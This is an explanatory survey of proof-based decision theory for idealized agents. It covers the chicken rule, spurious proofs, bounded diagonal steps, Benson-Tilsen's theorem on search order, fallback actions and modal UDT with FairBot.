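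Nesov did leave open the possibility that an agent could bring about the replacement by making itself unpredictable to S, for example with the chicken rule. Nobody would then have to locate the agent's copies. He was less sure that an outside observer, who can't change the agent's code, could use the idea to work out what depends on the agent.

### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen calls the rule "not a wholly satisfactory solution" and gives three reasons. The most natural is that the agent seems to undermine its self-knowledge by ensuring that S can't prove what the agent will do, when one would expect a better reasoner to know itself better.

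A commenter under the December post proposed an alternative rule that would allow such knowledge. The agent would drop the chicken step and choose the best action among those that S doesn't refute. Nesov objected that this lets S's proofs determine the decision. If S proved "A()=5" in the five-and-ten problem, the agent would exclude the 10 and take the 5 as the only remaining option. He called this a kind of fatalism, in which the agent asks what it will do according to the laws of nature when it should ask what to do. The chicken rule keeps every action available until the agent has compared their payoffs.

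This reply seems good within the formal model. The agent gives up advance knowledge of its own choice, and in the five-and-ten problem that knowledge leads it to take 5 instead of 10. Benson-Tilsen himself proves that, for one class of simple agents, only a search strategy that works like the rule guarantees the best action.

The reply is less convincing for an agent that learns about itself by observation. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent in the five-and-ten problem that pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. Anyone with access to its brain scans can show that it is about to choose 5. If the agent accepted this demonstration as a proof in S, the rule would make it take the 10, and the demonstration would be wrong. To keep S sound, the designer therefore has to exclude such forecasts, even if they are reliable when the agent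 doesn't hear them. Slepnev's setting excludes them automatically, because the agent has no inputs and S contains only mathematics and source code.

Benson-Tilsen next worries that an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the rule, though he leaves open whether it would. If S is sound, the rule never fires, so the agent loses nothing by keeping it, and without the rule it may act on a spurious proof. But the agent reasons in S, which can't prove that the rule never fires or what an exact copy of the agent would do in the five-and-ten problem. S can easily prove that a program consisting only of "return 10" gets 10. An agent that compares possible successors by their provable payoffs might well prefer that program, at least for a problem it already understands.

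The remaining objection is that the rule doesn't carry over well to probabilities. A probabilistic agent calculates its expected utility given that it takes action a. The probability of Q given P is the probability of both divided by the probability of P, so if the agent is certain that it won't take action a, it has to divide 0 by 0. This is the probabilistic counterpart of a spurious proof, since the condition no longer restricts the answer. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability 0. According to Benson-Tilsen, in a framework that Paul Christiano and colleagues developed for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the probability of such actions to an infinitesimal, which is above 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

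The division is then defined, but its result depends entirely on what the agent believes about the extremely unlikely cases in which it takes the action. The agent in the cosmic-ray example has the same problem. Benson-Tilsen concludes that agents that see every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to cripple their self-knowledge. He takes this as a reason to study agents that don't see every consequence and are therefore uncertain about mathematics as well as the world.

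The halting oracle drew less criticism than the chicken rule, although the oracle is the reason no computer can run the agent. *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) keeps a form of the rule in an agent that has no oracle.

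## Agents that keep the guarantee without an oracle

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* can apply the chicken rule to every proof in S, however long. A real program can apply the rule only to the proofs it has time to check. If the program stops checking too soon, a spurious proof may still mislead it, so its designer has to work out how many proofs it must check. Three LessWrong posts from early 2012 solve this problem in different ways.

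### A chicken rule with a deadline

Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, treats the chicken rule as one use of an older trick. No predictor can tell whether every program halts, because a program could run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. An agent can use the same trick, which Nesov calls a diagonal step, against a weaker predictor that it can simulate. If that predictor makes only correct predictions, it can't make any about this agent. In the chicken rule, the predictor is the agent's own theory S.

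An agent without an oracle only has to avoid predicting its action until it has decided. Suppose its designer knows that the natural proof of each action's payoff has length at most L. If the agent goes through proofs in order of length and keeps the first payoff for each action, it will have decided by the time it has checked every proof of length L. In outline, the agent looks like this:

```
def A():
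    # Step 1: the finite diagonal step
    run the proof search for M steps, shortest proofs first
    if it proves "A() is not a" for some action a:
        return a
    # Step 2: a payoff for every action
    restart the search and keep the first payoff for each action
    # Step 3: the better action
    return the action with the higher payoff
```

If M steps cover all proofs up to length L, the agent can't find a refutation of either action before it decides. But it might still find a spurious payoff, because a proof of "A()=1 implies U()=0" need not contain a proof of "A() is not 1". M has to cover proofs a little longer than 2L to exclude spurious payoffs as well.

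In Newcomb's problem with L = 1,000 symbols, suppose there were a 900-symbol spurious proof of "A()=1 implies U()=0". The agent might find it before the natural proof that action 1 pays 1,000,000, and then take both boxes. Since U() can't return both amounts, the two proofs together refute "A()=1". If combining them takes 50 more symbols, the refutation has at most 900 + 1,000 + 50 = 1,950 symbols. A diagonal step that stops at 1,000 could miss it, but one that continues to 2L + 50 = 2,050 would find a refutation and return an action that S refutes. That can't happen if S is sound, so the 900-symbol proof doesn't exist, and neither does any other spurious proof of up to 1,000 symbols. There may be one with 1,500, but the agent finds both natural payoffs before reaching it.

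Nesov assumes that S is sound, but here consistency is enough. If the agent acted on a refutation, it would halt, and S could prove which action it returned by tracing the run. S would then be inconsistent. This agent therefore keeps its guarantee even when S is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", a theory that makes the oracle agent take both boxes.

The guarantee is the same as with an oracle, except that the designer has to know L. The search also takes much longer, since doubling the proof length squares the number of strings to check.

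The commenter endoself questioned whether one can always choose M this way. The threshold is part of the agent's code, so raising it might lengthen the proofs about the agent. That would raise L and require a still higher threshold. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though not in his example, where the natural proofs don't depend on how A() is defined. In general, the designer needs a bound L that still holds after they use it to set the threshold.

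Whether such a bound exists can depend on how the code expresses the threshold. Suppose the proofs quote the agent's code, take 5,000 symbols apart from the threshold, and mention the threshold ten times. If the threshold is a proof length with five digits, L is 5,050. The diagonal step then has to cover 2 × 5,050 + 50 = 10,150 symbols, which is a five-digit number, consistent with the assumed length. If the code instead wrote out in full the number of strings to check, the proofs would be too long. With an alphabet of ten symbols, the number of strings of length 2L has about 2L digits, so a proof that quoted it couldn't be as short as L.

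### Predictors that the agent can simulate

Limits on computing power also create a new version of Newcomb's problem, called Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor is weak, and the agent is powerful enough to simulate it. After the simulation, the agent knows what is in the second box and gains an extra 1,000 by taking both boxes. The predictor therefore has to predict two-boxing, and the powerful agent gets only 1,000.

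Nesov proposed a second diagonal step, aimed at the predictor. The predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and predicts two-boxing if it fails. The agent spends at most M steps trying to find out the prediction, and takes both boxes if it can show that the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor expects one-boxing only if it has proved that the agent takes one box, so taking both boxes would make a proved statement false. If the predictor's theory is sound, the agent therefore can't learn of a one-boxing prediction within those M steps. It might still prove within that time that the predictor expects one-boxing if the agent takes one box, and it needs only this conditional statement.

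Dai objected that running the predictor yields a proof of its prediction, whose length is proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that checks all proofs of that length will find it. Nesov answered that the agent decides before reaching that proof, because the proof of the conditional statement is shorter, and that M is tiny compared with what the agent could compute. He did not prove that both programs behave this way, and listed it as an open problem.

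The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure. An agent needs "I cooperate" to be unprovable before it decides, and it needs "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates" to stay provable. Dai asked how an agent could know which parts of the world to treat as opponents and make unpredictable. Nesov suggested doing this for all sorts of facts, as long as the agent could still predict them given its own action. He thought this might define gaining control over an event. That definition would fit his account of ambient control.

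### Lower bounds instead of exact payoffs

*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, posted in January 2012, describes an agent that has no chicken rule and closely resembles the one in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. For t steps, the agent collects theorems of the form "A()=a implies U() is at least u", where u is a fraction in standard form. It then returns the action with the highest u.

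As with the 2010 agent, taking the maximum guarantees a payoff of at least the highest u found, if S is sound. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box if t is large enough for it to prove that action 1 pays at least 1,000,000.

The agent can handle real-valued payoffs because it only compares fractions. Suppose action 1 pays π, about 3.1416, and action 2 pays 22/7, about 3.1429. After a short search, the agent may have proved a lower bound of 3.14 for action 1 and only 3 for action 2. It then takes action 1 and gets about 0.0013 less than it could have. A longer search will prove that action 2 pays at least 3.142. The agent is then guaranteed at least 3.142, which is more than action 1 pays, so it takes action 2.

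Some readers doubted that this would always work. One noted that there is no highest fraction below an irrational payoff, so the agent has to stop at some point and may choose badly. The reply was that a fraction lies between any two different payoffs, and proving that fraction as a lower bound for the better action is enough. Another objection was that the proved bounds might approach 100 forever without reaching it, while the other action had already scored 100. But if the better action provably pays more than 100, a search that covers every proof eventually finds a bound above 100. The reader who raised this objection accepted the answer.

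Spurious proofs become a problem again if the agent also proves upper bounds and acts once the payoff ranges no longer overlap, unless it has the chicken rule. If S quickly proves "A() is not 1", it can prove that one-boxing pays exactly 0, which is less than the 1,000 it correctly proves for two-boxing. The agent then takes both boxes, which makes "A() is not 1" true.

The upper bound causes the problem here because it gives the agent a reason to reject one-boxing, and once the agent has rejected an action, every bound on that action is true. A lower bound can only count in favour of an action. The agent will replace a lower bound that is too low when it finds a higher one. If the bound is too high, the agent takes the action and the bound turns out false, which can't happen if S is sound.

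A commenter on the post suggested avoiding the time limit by having the agent look for a direct comparison, such as a proof that two-boxing pays less than one-boxing, whatever one-boxing pays. The commenter doubted that this exact form would work.

### A limit that the agent sets for itself

*A model of UDT without proof limits*, from later in March 2012, has the agent choose how far to apply the chicken rule after it has found some proofs. Its example is a world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The agent works in three steps:

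1. It searches for proofs of "A()=a implies U()=u" until it has one for every action.
2. It takes L to be the length of the longest proof it has found, and searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for one of "A() is not a". If it finds one, it returns a.
3. Otherwise it returns the action with the highest payoff from step 1.

Here the agent measures L, so the designer doesn't have to know it. Suppose step 1 found a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0. A proof has to state what it proves, so L is probably at least as large as the source code of U(). If that code has 200 symbols, step 2 covers proofs of up to 10^200 symbols, which is more than enough for the natural proof that action 2 yields 10. The two proofs together give a short refutation of "A()=2". Step 2 would find this refutation and the agent would return 2, even though S had proved that it wouldn't. So if S is sound, step 1 can't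 find such a spurious proof.

Step 2 makes the agent's run enormously long, so the agent decides before it could reach a spurious proof. Several readers couldn't see this purpose. One argued that a sound system wouldn't produce spurious proofs anyway, but even a sound S proves spurious implications once it has traced the agent's whole run. Another complained that step 2 does nothing useful when it finds a refutation. Step 2 isn't meant to find one; as a reply explained, its presence in the code makes the spurious proofs long.

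A reader also asked why the limit has to grow so fast, since L + 1 would already catch any argument that starts by refuting an action. Someone agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, and said that faster growth was mainly for reassurance and to make the agent easier to analyse. Nesov explained that the agent takes the first moral argument it finds and will "actively defend it against any close competition". With L + 1, a rival argument might be only ten symbols longer, and there would be little reason to consider the shorter one more natural.

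The correctness argument fails if the natural proof is longer than 10^L. A short world program can still require a very long proof, as in the long-computation example that Slepnev posted as cousin_it. The post on proof limits says someone could probably construct a world in which this agent fails, but gives no example. A comment under it says the agent provably fails in Agent Simulates Predictor.

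The argument also has to be checked for each world program, and may fail if an equivalent program replaces U(). According to the post, this is acceptable because programs that return the same value can still pose different decision problems.

One comment pointed to work on partial consistency in ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory. ZF can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but for each number n it can prove that no contradiction has a proof of length n or less, and the length of this proof grows only as a polynomial in n. This bears on how well an agent with a limit can predict itself, since checking every string would take exponentially long. The diagonal step compares the lengths of a few particular proofs, so it doesn't rely on self-prediction taking exponentially long.

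All the agents with a diagonal step depend on not proving their own action too soon. In May 2012 Nesov sketched a theory that was meant to allow such proofs. The agent watches for a proof of an undefined symbol B, and takes a certain action when it finds one. A new axiom says, roughly, that B is true if a proof of B would lead to the highest utility. A proof of B causes the action but doesn't make B true, so Löb's theorem doesn't make the theory prove every action at once. One reader had expected it to, because proving an action causes the agent to take it. The theory's flaw is that once it proves that utility is at its maximum, every statement satisfies the axiom's condition, and the theory proves everything. This didn't seem to happen before that point, and Nesov hoped for a version in which it never would.

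### Comparing the designs

The table assumes that S is sound.

| Design | What the designer must know | Does it halt? | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite diagonal step | An upper bound L on the natural proofs for all actions | Yes, if the bound is correct | The natural payoff for every action, and the best action |
| Lower bounds | A time t long enough to prove a bound for the best action that exceeds the other payoffs | Always | At least the highest bound found; the best action if t is long enough |
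| Self-set limit | That the natural proofs are shorter than 10^L, for the L the agent will find | Only if S proves a payoff for every action | The natural payoff for every action, and the best action |

The lower-bound agent requires the least from its designer, who can ignore the proofs for inferior actions. If t is too small, the agent still gets at least the payoff it has proved. But it may believe that a rejected action would have given a far lower payoff than it really would. The diagonal step rules out such beliefs, as long as the designer has a bound for every action's proof, including actions the agent will reject.

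The self-set limit removes the number from the agent's code, but showing that the agent works still requires most of the same knowledge. Replacing 10^L with a faster-growing function would cover more worlds, but no computable function covers them all, for the same reason that no general formula gives a sufficient limit for the 2010 agent.

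## How the order of the search fixes the choice

An agent that follows the chicken rule can test the possible payoffs of an action in any order, because at most one of them has a proof. Without the rule, the order can determine which action the agent takes, and in 2011 Slepnev knew of no way to reason about this formally. In August 2014 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen found one for a simple class of agents. *UDT with Known Search Order* predicts such an agent's choice from two numbers for each action: its actual payoff and the first payoff the agent tests for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Benson-Tilsen was a research associate, released the paper that October. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), playing chicken is "the only way to guarantee optimal behavior" for these agents.

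### The agent and its world

The agent is the halting-oracle agent without its first step:

```
def A():
    for a in actions:
        for v in values[a]:
            if S proves "A()=a implies U()=v":
                record[a] = v
                break
    return the action a with the highest record[a]
    (if several actions tie, the one with the highest number)
```

Here S is PA, which the argument assumes to be sound. Each action has its own list of values, which contains every possible payoff once, in an order the designer chooses. The lists are part of the agent's code, so S can prove facts about them. The oracle reports whether a proof of any length exists, so proof length has no effect.

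The world program checks which action A() takes and returns the payoff for that action. To do this, it has to find out what an oracle-using program does, so Benson-Tilsen gives it a stronger oracle, which can tell whether programs with an ordinary halting oracle will halt. The world satisfies two conditions:

- **Only the action matters.** Any two programs that take the same action get the same payoff. Each action a therefore has a true payoff u(a), even if the agent doesn't take it, namely what any program that takes a would receive.
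- **The world is transparent.** For every action a, S proves "A()=a implies U()=u(a)".

Transparency ensures that each of the agent's searches ends. Even if a list is infinitely long, the true payoff is on it and has a proof, so the search stops there or earlier.

### What the agent records

Let f(a) be the first value on the list for action a. The first lemma is that the agent records either f(a) or u(a), whatever else is on the list. The proof takes four steps:

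1. S proves "A()=a implies U()=u(a)", because the world is transparent. The agent therefore records u(a) unless it finds a proof for some value v that comes earlier on the list.
2. If it finds one, S proves both that a implies a payoff of u(a) and that a implies a payoff of v. U() can't return both, so S proves "A() is not a".
3. S then proves every implication that starts with "A()=a", including the one for f(a).
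4. The agent tests f(a) before any other value for a, so f(a) is what it records.

A list that starts with 0, 5, 10 therefore has the same effect as one that starts with 0, 10, 5. The record depends only on whether S refutes a, meaning that it proves the agent won't take a. If S refutes a, the agent records f(a); otherwise it records u(a). This reasoning also works inside S, so the next step can use Löb's theorem.

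### Why exactly one action is safe

To handle ties, write x ≻ y, read "x beats y", for values x and y of two different actions if x is larger than y, or if they are equal and x belongs to the action that wins ties. For any two actions a and b:

- a is **above** b if u(a) ≻ u(b).
- a **dominates** b if u(a) ≻ f(b) and f(a) ≻ f(b).
- a is **safe** if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates a.

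An action above another is the better one, apart from ties. Domination is less intuitive, because a bad action can dominate a good one. Action a dominates b if the agent's record for a beats f(b), whether that record is u(a) or f(a).

The agent never takes an action that another action dominates. Suppose a dominates b. We reason inside S. If S proves that A() is not b, the agent records f(b) for b. Its record for a is higher than f(b), so it doesn't take b. S therefore proves "if S proves that A() is not b, then A() is not b". By Löb's theorem, S proves that A() is not b, and since S is sound, the agent doesn't take b.

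A safe action must also dominate every action above it. To see that the agent's choice always does, suppose the agent takes a although b is above a:

1. S is sound, so it doesn't refute a, and the agent records u(a).
2. The record for b must lose to u(a). It can't be u(b), because b is above a. It is therefore f(b), and u(a) ≻ f(b).
3. Suppose a doesn't dominate b. Then f(a) must be the value that fails to beat f(b), so f(b) ≻ f(a).
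4. S can verify that the agent records f(b) for b, since this follows from the existence of a proof. S can therefore also prove that if it refuted a, the agent would record f(a), which loses to f(b), and wouldn't take a.
5. By Löb's theorem, S refutes a. This contradicts the first step.

So whatever action the agent takes is safe. The theorem adds that any such problem has exactly one safe action. There is at least one because the agent always halts and takes an action. To show there is only one, suppose a is safe. Then a dominates every action above it, so none of those is safe. An action below a would have to dominate a to be safe, and none does.

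A person who knows the payoffs and the first values can find the safe action with pencil and paper, although no computer can run the agent. In a comparison of two actions, the worse one wins if it dominates the better one, and otherwise the better one wins. Benson-Tilsen shows that these comparisons never form a cycle, so one can go through the actions once and keep the winner so far, which takes nine comparisons for ten actions.

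### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose the agent chooses between the two bills, and ties go to the 10. The 10 is above the 5, so the agent takes the 5 only if the 5 dominates the 10. This happens exactly when the first value tested for the 10 is below both 5 and the first value tested for the 5.

| First value for the 5 | First value for the 10 | Record for the 5 | Record for the 10 | Bill taken |
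|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | the 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | the 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | the 10 |
| anything up to 7 | 7 | the first value | 10 | the 10 |
| anything above 7 | 7 | 5 | 10 | the 10 |

The top row is the order that produced the original spurious proof. In the row below it, neither of the first values is a payoff the agent could receive, but the result is the same. If S proves that the agent does not take the 10, the agent records 2 for the 10, which is less than the 3 or 5 it records for the 5. By Löb's theorem, S does prove this.

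When both lists start with 0, the agent takes the 10, but its comparison is still partly spurious. If S refutes the 5, the agent records 0 for it and either 0 or 10 for the 10. It takes the 10 in both cases, because ties go to the 10. By Löb's theorem, S therefore does refute the 5, and the agent compares a true 10 with a spurious 0. As in cousin_it's example of a correct choice made for the wrong reason, the payoff gives no sign of the error. If ties went to the 5, the same two lists would lead the agent to take the 5 and get 5 less.

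Starting the list for the 10 with 7 ensures that the agent never takes the 5, even though neither bill pays 7. Suppose the agent took the 5. Since S is sound, the agent's record for the 5 would be 5. But its record for the 10 would be 7 or 10, both higher than 5, so it would have taken the 10, which contradicts the assumption.

Whether 7 is high enough depends on the alternatives. Take three bills worth 5, 10 and 20, whose lists start with 5, 8 and 7 respectively. The 5 bill doesn't dominate the 10 bill, because 8 is more than 5, so the 10 bill wins that comparison. But the 10 bill dominates the 20 bill, since both 8 and 10 are more than 7. The agent therefore takes the 10 bill and gets half of the 20 it could have had.

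### Testing the highest value first

A designer who knew every payoff could use the theorem to choose first values that are just high enough, but the agent is supposed to find the payoffs itself. If the designer knows only which actions are available and which payoffs are possible, then by the corollary, the only search strategy that guarantees the best action is to start every list with a value at least as high as any possible payoff.

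The proof that lower values fail uses the action with the lowest first value. Call this action b, and suppose that its first value is 100 and that payoffs have no upper limit. The true payoff of some other action a might be 101. The first value of a is also above 100, since b has the lowest, so a dominates b and the agent won't take b. This argument doesn't depend on the true payoff of b, which could be 1,000,000. The agent would then get at most 101 from a choice between these two actions. The same construction works for any number in place of 100.

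If payoffs have no upper limit, no number is high enough to start a list, so every list has to start with a symbol ∞ that counts as larger than any number. No true payoff exceeds ∞, so no action dominates another. The agent takes the safe action, which is the one with the highest true payoff.

This amounts to the chicken rule. U() never returns ∞, so S can prove "A()=a implies U()=∞" only if it proves that the agent won't take a. The first test in each list therefore uses the oracle to check whether S has proved this. If it has, the agent records ∞ for a, which is higher than any ordinary payoff. The agent then takes a or another action for which it has recorded ∞. Either way, it takes an action that S has proved it won't take, which can't happen if S is sound. The only difference from the explicit rule is that this agent goes through the remaining lists before it acts.

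If there is a highest possible payoff, it can take the place of ∞. The corollary is then slightly too strong, because the action that wins all ties can safely start with the second-highest value. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, ties go to action 2, and the list for action 1 starts with 10 and the list for action 2 with 5. To dominate action 2, action 1 would have to pay 10, the only payoff above 5. But then action 2 can't pay more, so the agent loses nothing. This exception doesn't arise when there is no highest payoff.

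*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) builds this order into its definition of a proof-based agent. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the policies in turn and returns the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome. The paper's example is a blackmailer who has read the agent's original code and can release a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost the agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and the blackmailer will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. Starting with 0, the agent finds no proof that paying leads to it, then finds a proof that refusing does, so it refuses without testing the other outcomes.

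The best-first order protects the agent only because the result of the search decides what the agent does. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* also applies the procedure to a program that always picks Low, in a world where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA easily proves that this program picks neither High nor Med, so it also proves that picking either one would yield 3. The procedure may then name Med as the best choice, depending on which policy it tests first. The program still picks Low, so no contradiction rules out the spurious proof.

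### Agents that take the maximum over all proofs

The theorem assumes that the agent stops at the first provable value for each action. It doesn't cover an agent that collects every value it can prove and takes the action with the highest, as Slepnev's 2010 agent does up to its length limit. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) describes a version with unlimited proofs and a finite number of outcomes. That agent finds every provable action-outcome pair and takes the action from the pair with the best outcome.

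Slepnev commented that this version had dropped the chicken rule, and that he couldn't remember why the rule had been necessary. Fallenstein answered that the 2011 agent needed it because it looked for only one payoff per action. An agent that takes the maximum follows the rule implicitly, because if it can prove that it won't take an action, it can also prove that the action leads to the best outcome on the list, and so has a reason to take that action. An agent that stops early also follows the rule implicitly if it tests the best outcome first.

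The post originally claimed that such an agent can prove no spurious implications. Fallenstein found an exception in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose 10 is the best possible outcome and ties go to taking the 10. PA proves that taking the 10 brings 10, and no other pair of action and outcome can do better or win a tie, so PA can prove that the agent takes the 10. PA therefore also proves that the agent doesn't take the 5, and the agent finds a spurious proof that taking the 5 would bring 10 too. This does no harm, since the agent takes the 10 anyway. Fallenstein corrected the claim to say that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious implications, and Slepnev agreed.

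The same exception affects an argument in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, which cites Benson-Tilsen for the reliability of its best-first agent. The argument is that PA can't refute any policy, because the agent would then return that policy. But if the agent tests the 10 before the 5, it returns the 10 after a single successful test, and PA can verify that run and refute the 5. This step of the argument therefore fails, but the paper's conclusion holds because the agent still chooses the best policy.

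### When S doesn't know the order

According to Benson-Tilsen, the danger comes from the agent's knowledge of its own search order. Hiding the order from S shows this. Suppose the list for the 5 starts with 5, and the code makes the list for the 10 start with 0 if S is consistent and with 7 if it is not. The agent can use its oracle to find out which case holds. S is consistent, so the list for the 10 starts with 0. If the code gave the starting values 5 and 0 directly, the agent would take the 5.

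But S can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out the case where the list starts with 7. In that case S would refute everything, and the agent would record 5 for the 5 and 7 for the 10, then take the 10. S therefore can't refute that the agent takes the 10, so the agent records the true payoff of 10 and takes the 10. This agent's lists contain the same values in the same order as those of the agent that takes the 5. The two agents differ only in what S can prove about that order.

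An ordinary program's order can't be hidden this way, because if a computation that halts produces the list, S can trace the computation and prove what the list contains.

### Searching in order of length

The theorem is also about the order of values, but a program without an oracle would more naturally search proofs in order of length. Slepnev's objection to relying on length, from the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, applies to such a program because one can alter a formal system to make chosen proofs longer. For instance, the rules could require any proof of "A()=10 implies U()=10" to include a million lines of filler. The altered system would have the same theorems, so an agent that asks an oracle whether a proof exists would behave as before. But an agent that accepts the shortest proof for each action might now find a spurious proof about the 10 first.

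Natural proofs also need not be shorter in an unaltered system. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that if an assumption has two incompatible consequences, and one has a much shorter proof, that one is genuine. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 has a payoff of 5, and action 1 has a payoff of 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent searches for a proof, up to length n, that action 1 implies a payoff of 10. It takes action 1 if it finds one and action 2 otherwise.

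PA is consistent, so one would expect action 1 to pay 10. But PA has a short proof that "A()=1 implies U()=0":

1. Assume that the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then PA is consistent, and the agent has found a proof that action 1 implies 10.
2. PA can check that proof and follow the agent's run, so PA proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.
3. PA therefore proves the assumption made in step 1. Since PA is consistent, adding the assumption to it can't produce a contradiction.
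4. So PA with this assumption proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it is inconsistent, and PA alone refutes the assumption.

The length of this proof grows only with the logarithm of n, but a proof that action 1 implies 10 has to be longer than n. If a shorter one existed, the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA could prove that U() returns 10 by tracing the run. PA would then have proved its own consistency. Because the agent takes action 2, PA can eventually prove that action 1 implies 10, but only vacuously, by tracing the failed search. A shortest-first search would find the payoff of 0 long before the payoff of 10.

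If the agent's search had no length limit, PA wouldn't prove that action 1 implies 10, and the world wouldn't be transparent. The theorem would then give no prediction, even though the payoff depends only on the action.

### Worlds that respond to more than the action

The theorem also requires that every program taking the same action gets the same payoff. This fails when other players respond to how the agent reasons. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives an example, which it credits to Slepnev, in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know in detail how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human therefore writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee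 this and write 1, which it does.

Once the human has written 9, the agent's best reply is 1, and searching in a different order would not find a better one. But the human wrote 9 because of the agent's reputation for prediction. Against a simpler program that the human expected to write 5 regardless, the human might have written 5, and that program would have received $5 instead of this agent's $1.

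## What the agent does when it finds no proof

Benson-Tilsen's theorem covers only worlds in which S proves a payoff for every action. In other worlds the agent may finish all its tests without finding a usable proof, so its program needs a default action to return in that case. The choice of default made little difference for Slepnev's 2010 agent, but it matters more when other programs try to prove what the agent will do.

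### Giving up, or counting a missing payoff as zero

The three-step agent of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has no default and stops with an error if there is any action for which S proves no payoff. For example, if S proves that action 1 yields 10 but proves nothing about action 2, the agent stops even though it has already found a proof of a good payoff. This design treats such problems as outside the agent's scope. It also leaves the world program incompletely specified, because U() calls A() and has no action to use if A() returns none.

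A commenter found this too strict and proposed a variant in which the agent looks for a provable positive payoff for each action. If it finds none for an action a, it adds "A()=a implies U()=0" to the axioms of S for this decision only. It then takes the action with the highest payoff. The commenter reasoned that if nothing can be proved in S about an action's payoff, there is no reason to favor one payoff over another, so the possibilities average out to 0.

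Read literally, the proposal also adds the axiom for an action with a proved loss. S would then prove two different payoffs for that action, and so prove that the agent doesn't take it, which brings back every spurious implication. The agent could avoid this by adding the axiom only where it has no proof at all, but the rule would still depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. Suppose S proves that action 1 yields 5 and proves no payoff for action 2. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes action 1. If we subtract 10 from every payoff, the agent compares −5 with 0 and takes action 2, although the difference between the two actions' payoffs hasn't changed.

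Slepnev replied that a variant like this would work, but that he was uncomfortable calling it optimal in a world where some actions have no provable payoff. He considered an agent optimal if it takes whichever action S proves to be best. The variant takes action 1 and gets 5 even if action 2 would yield 10, and S doesn't prove that action 1 was the best choice. He added that such worlds often come from games between players in different positions, and that he didn't want to suggest he had a good solution for those.

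A 2012 design uses probabilities to make up for missing proofs. The agent considers every way of assigning true or false to the sentences of arithmetic up to some enormous length. It discards the assignments that a long but limited search refutes, gives the rest equal weight, and calculates an average payoff for each action. A chicken rule for actions with probability 0 ensures that every average is defined, so the agent never needs a default. But the equal weights are still an arbitrary choice, which the designer made for lack of a better idea.

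### Returning a fixed action

Most later agents return some action when they find no proof. The version that Slepnev first posted in 2014, as cousin_it, lets the designer choose any action to return when no implication is provable. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (Fallenstein, 2015) explains that version with two sample programs. One falls back on the last action in its list and the other on the first, but nothing in the post depends on the difference. The first program runs in a world that yields 10 for one action and 5 for the other, so it finds a proof on its first test and never reaches the fallback.

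The fallback matters more in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). The program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. They cooperate because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation and defects only by default.

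### Evaluating provability in stages

To find out whether an agent uses its default, we need to know which of its proof searches fail. We can decide this for agents whose actions depend only on whether PA proves certain statements about actions and payoffs, although no general method can decide it for arbitrary statements of arithmetic. We can write such agents in provability logic, which adds to "and", "or" and "not" a symbol □, where □P means "PA proves P". Logicians call operators like □ "modal", so the proof-search agent written this way is called modal UDT.

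The agent's formulas may mention the world only inside a □. This is because the world program runs the agent, so the agent can reason about the world program but can't run it. The world's formulas have no such restriction. *A primer on provability logic* (Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the theorem that makes this setup useful: the agent's formulas and the world's together have a solution, any two solutions are provably equivalent, and a computer can find one.

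Barasz and colleagues calculate solutions with Kripke semantics, which interprets □ by means of possible worlds. For provability logic, it is enough to consider worlds in a chain, which we can number as stages 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rules are:

- "PA proves P" is true at a stage if P is true at all earlier stages.
- Everything else, such as the agent's action and its payoff, follows from the programs and from what is provable at that stage.
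- The value that eventually persists is the actual one.

No stage comes before stage 1, so every statement counts as provable there, including contradictions. Stage 1 describes what would happen if PA were inconsistent, so "PA is consistent" is false there and true from stage 2 on. Since PA proves only what holds at every stage, it doesn't prove its own consistency, in agreement with Gödel's second theorem.

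A statement of the form "PA proves P" can change from true to false at a later stage, but never back. If the same relevant statements are provable at two successive stages, the programs do the same thing at both, and nothing changes afterwards. The calculation for a finite list of tests therefore always ends.

When two FairBots play each other, both cooperate at stage 1 because everything is provable there. At each later stage, both have cooperated at every earlier stage, so each finds its proof and cooperates again. Against a program that always defects, FairBot still cooperates at stage 1, but from stage 2 on it finds no proof and defects.

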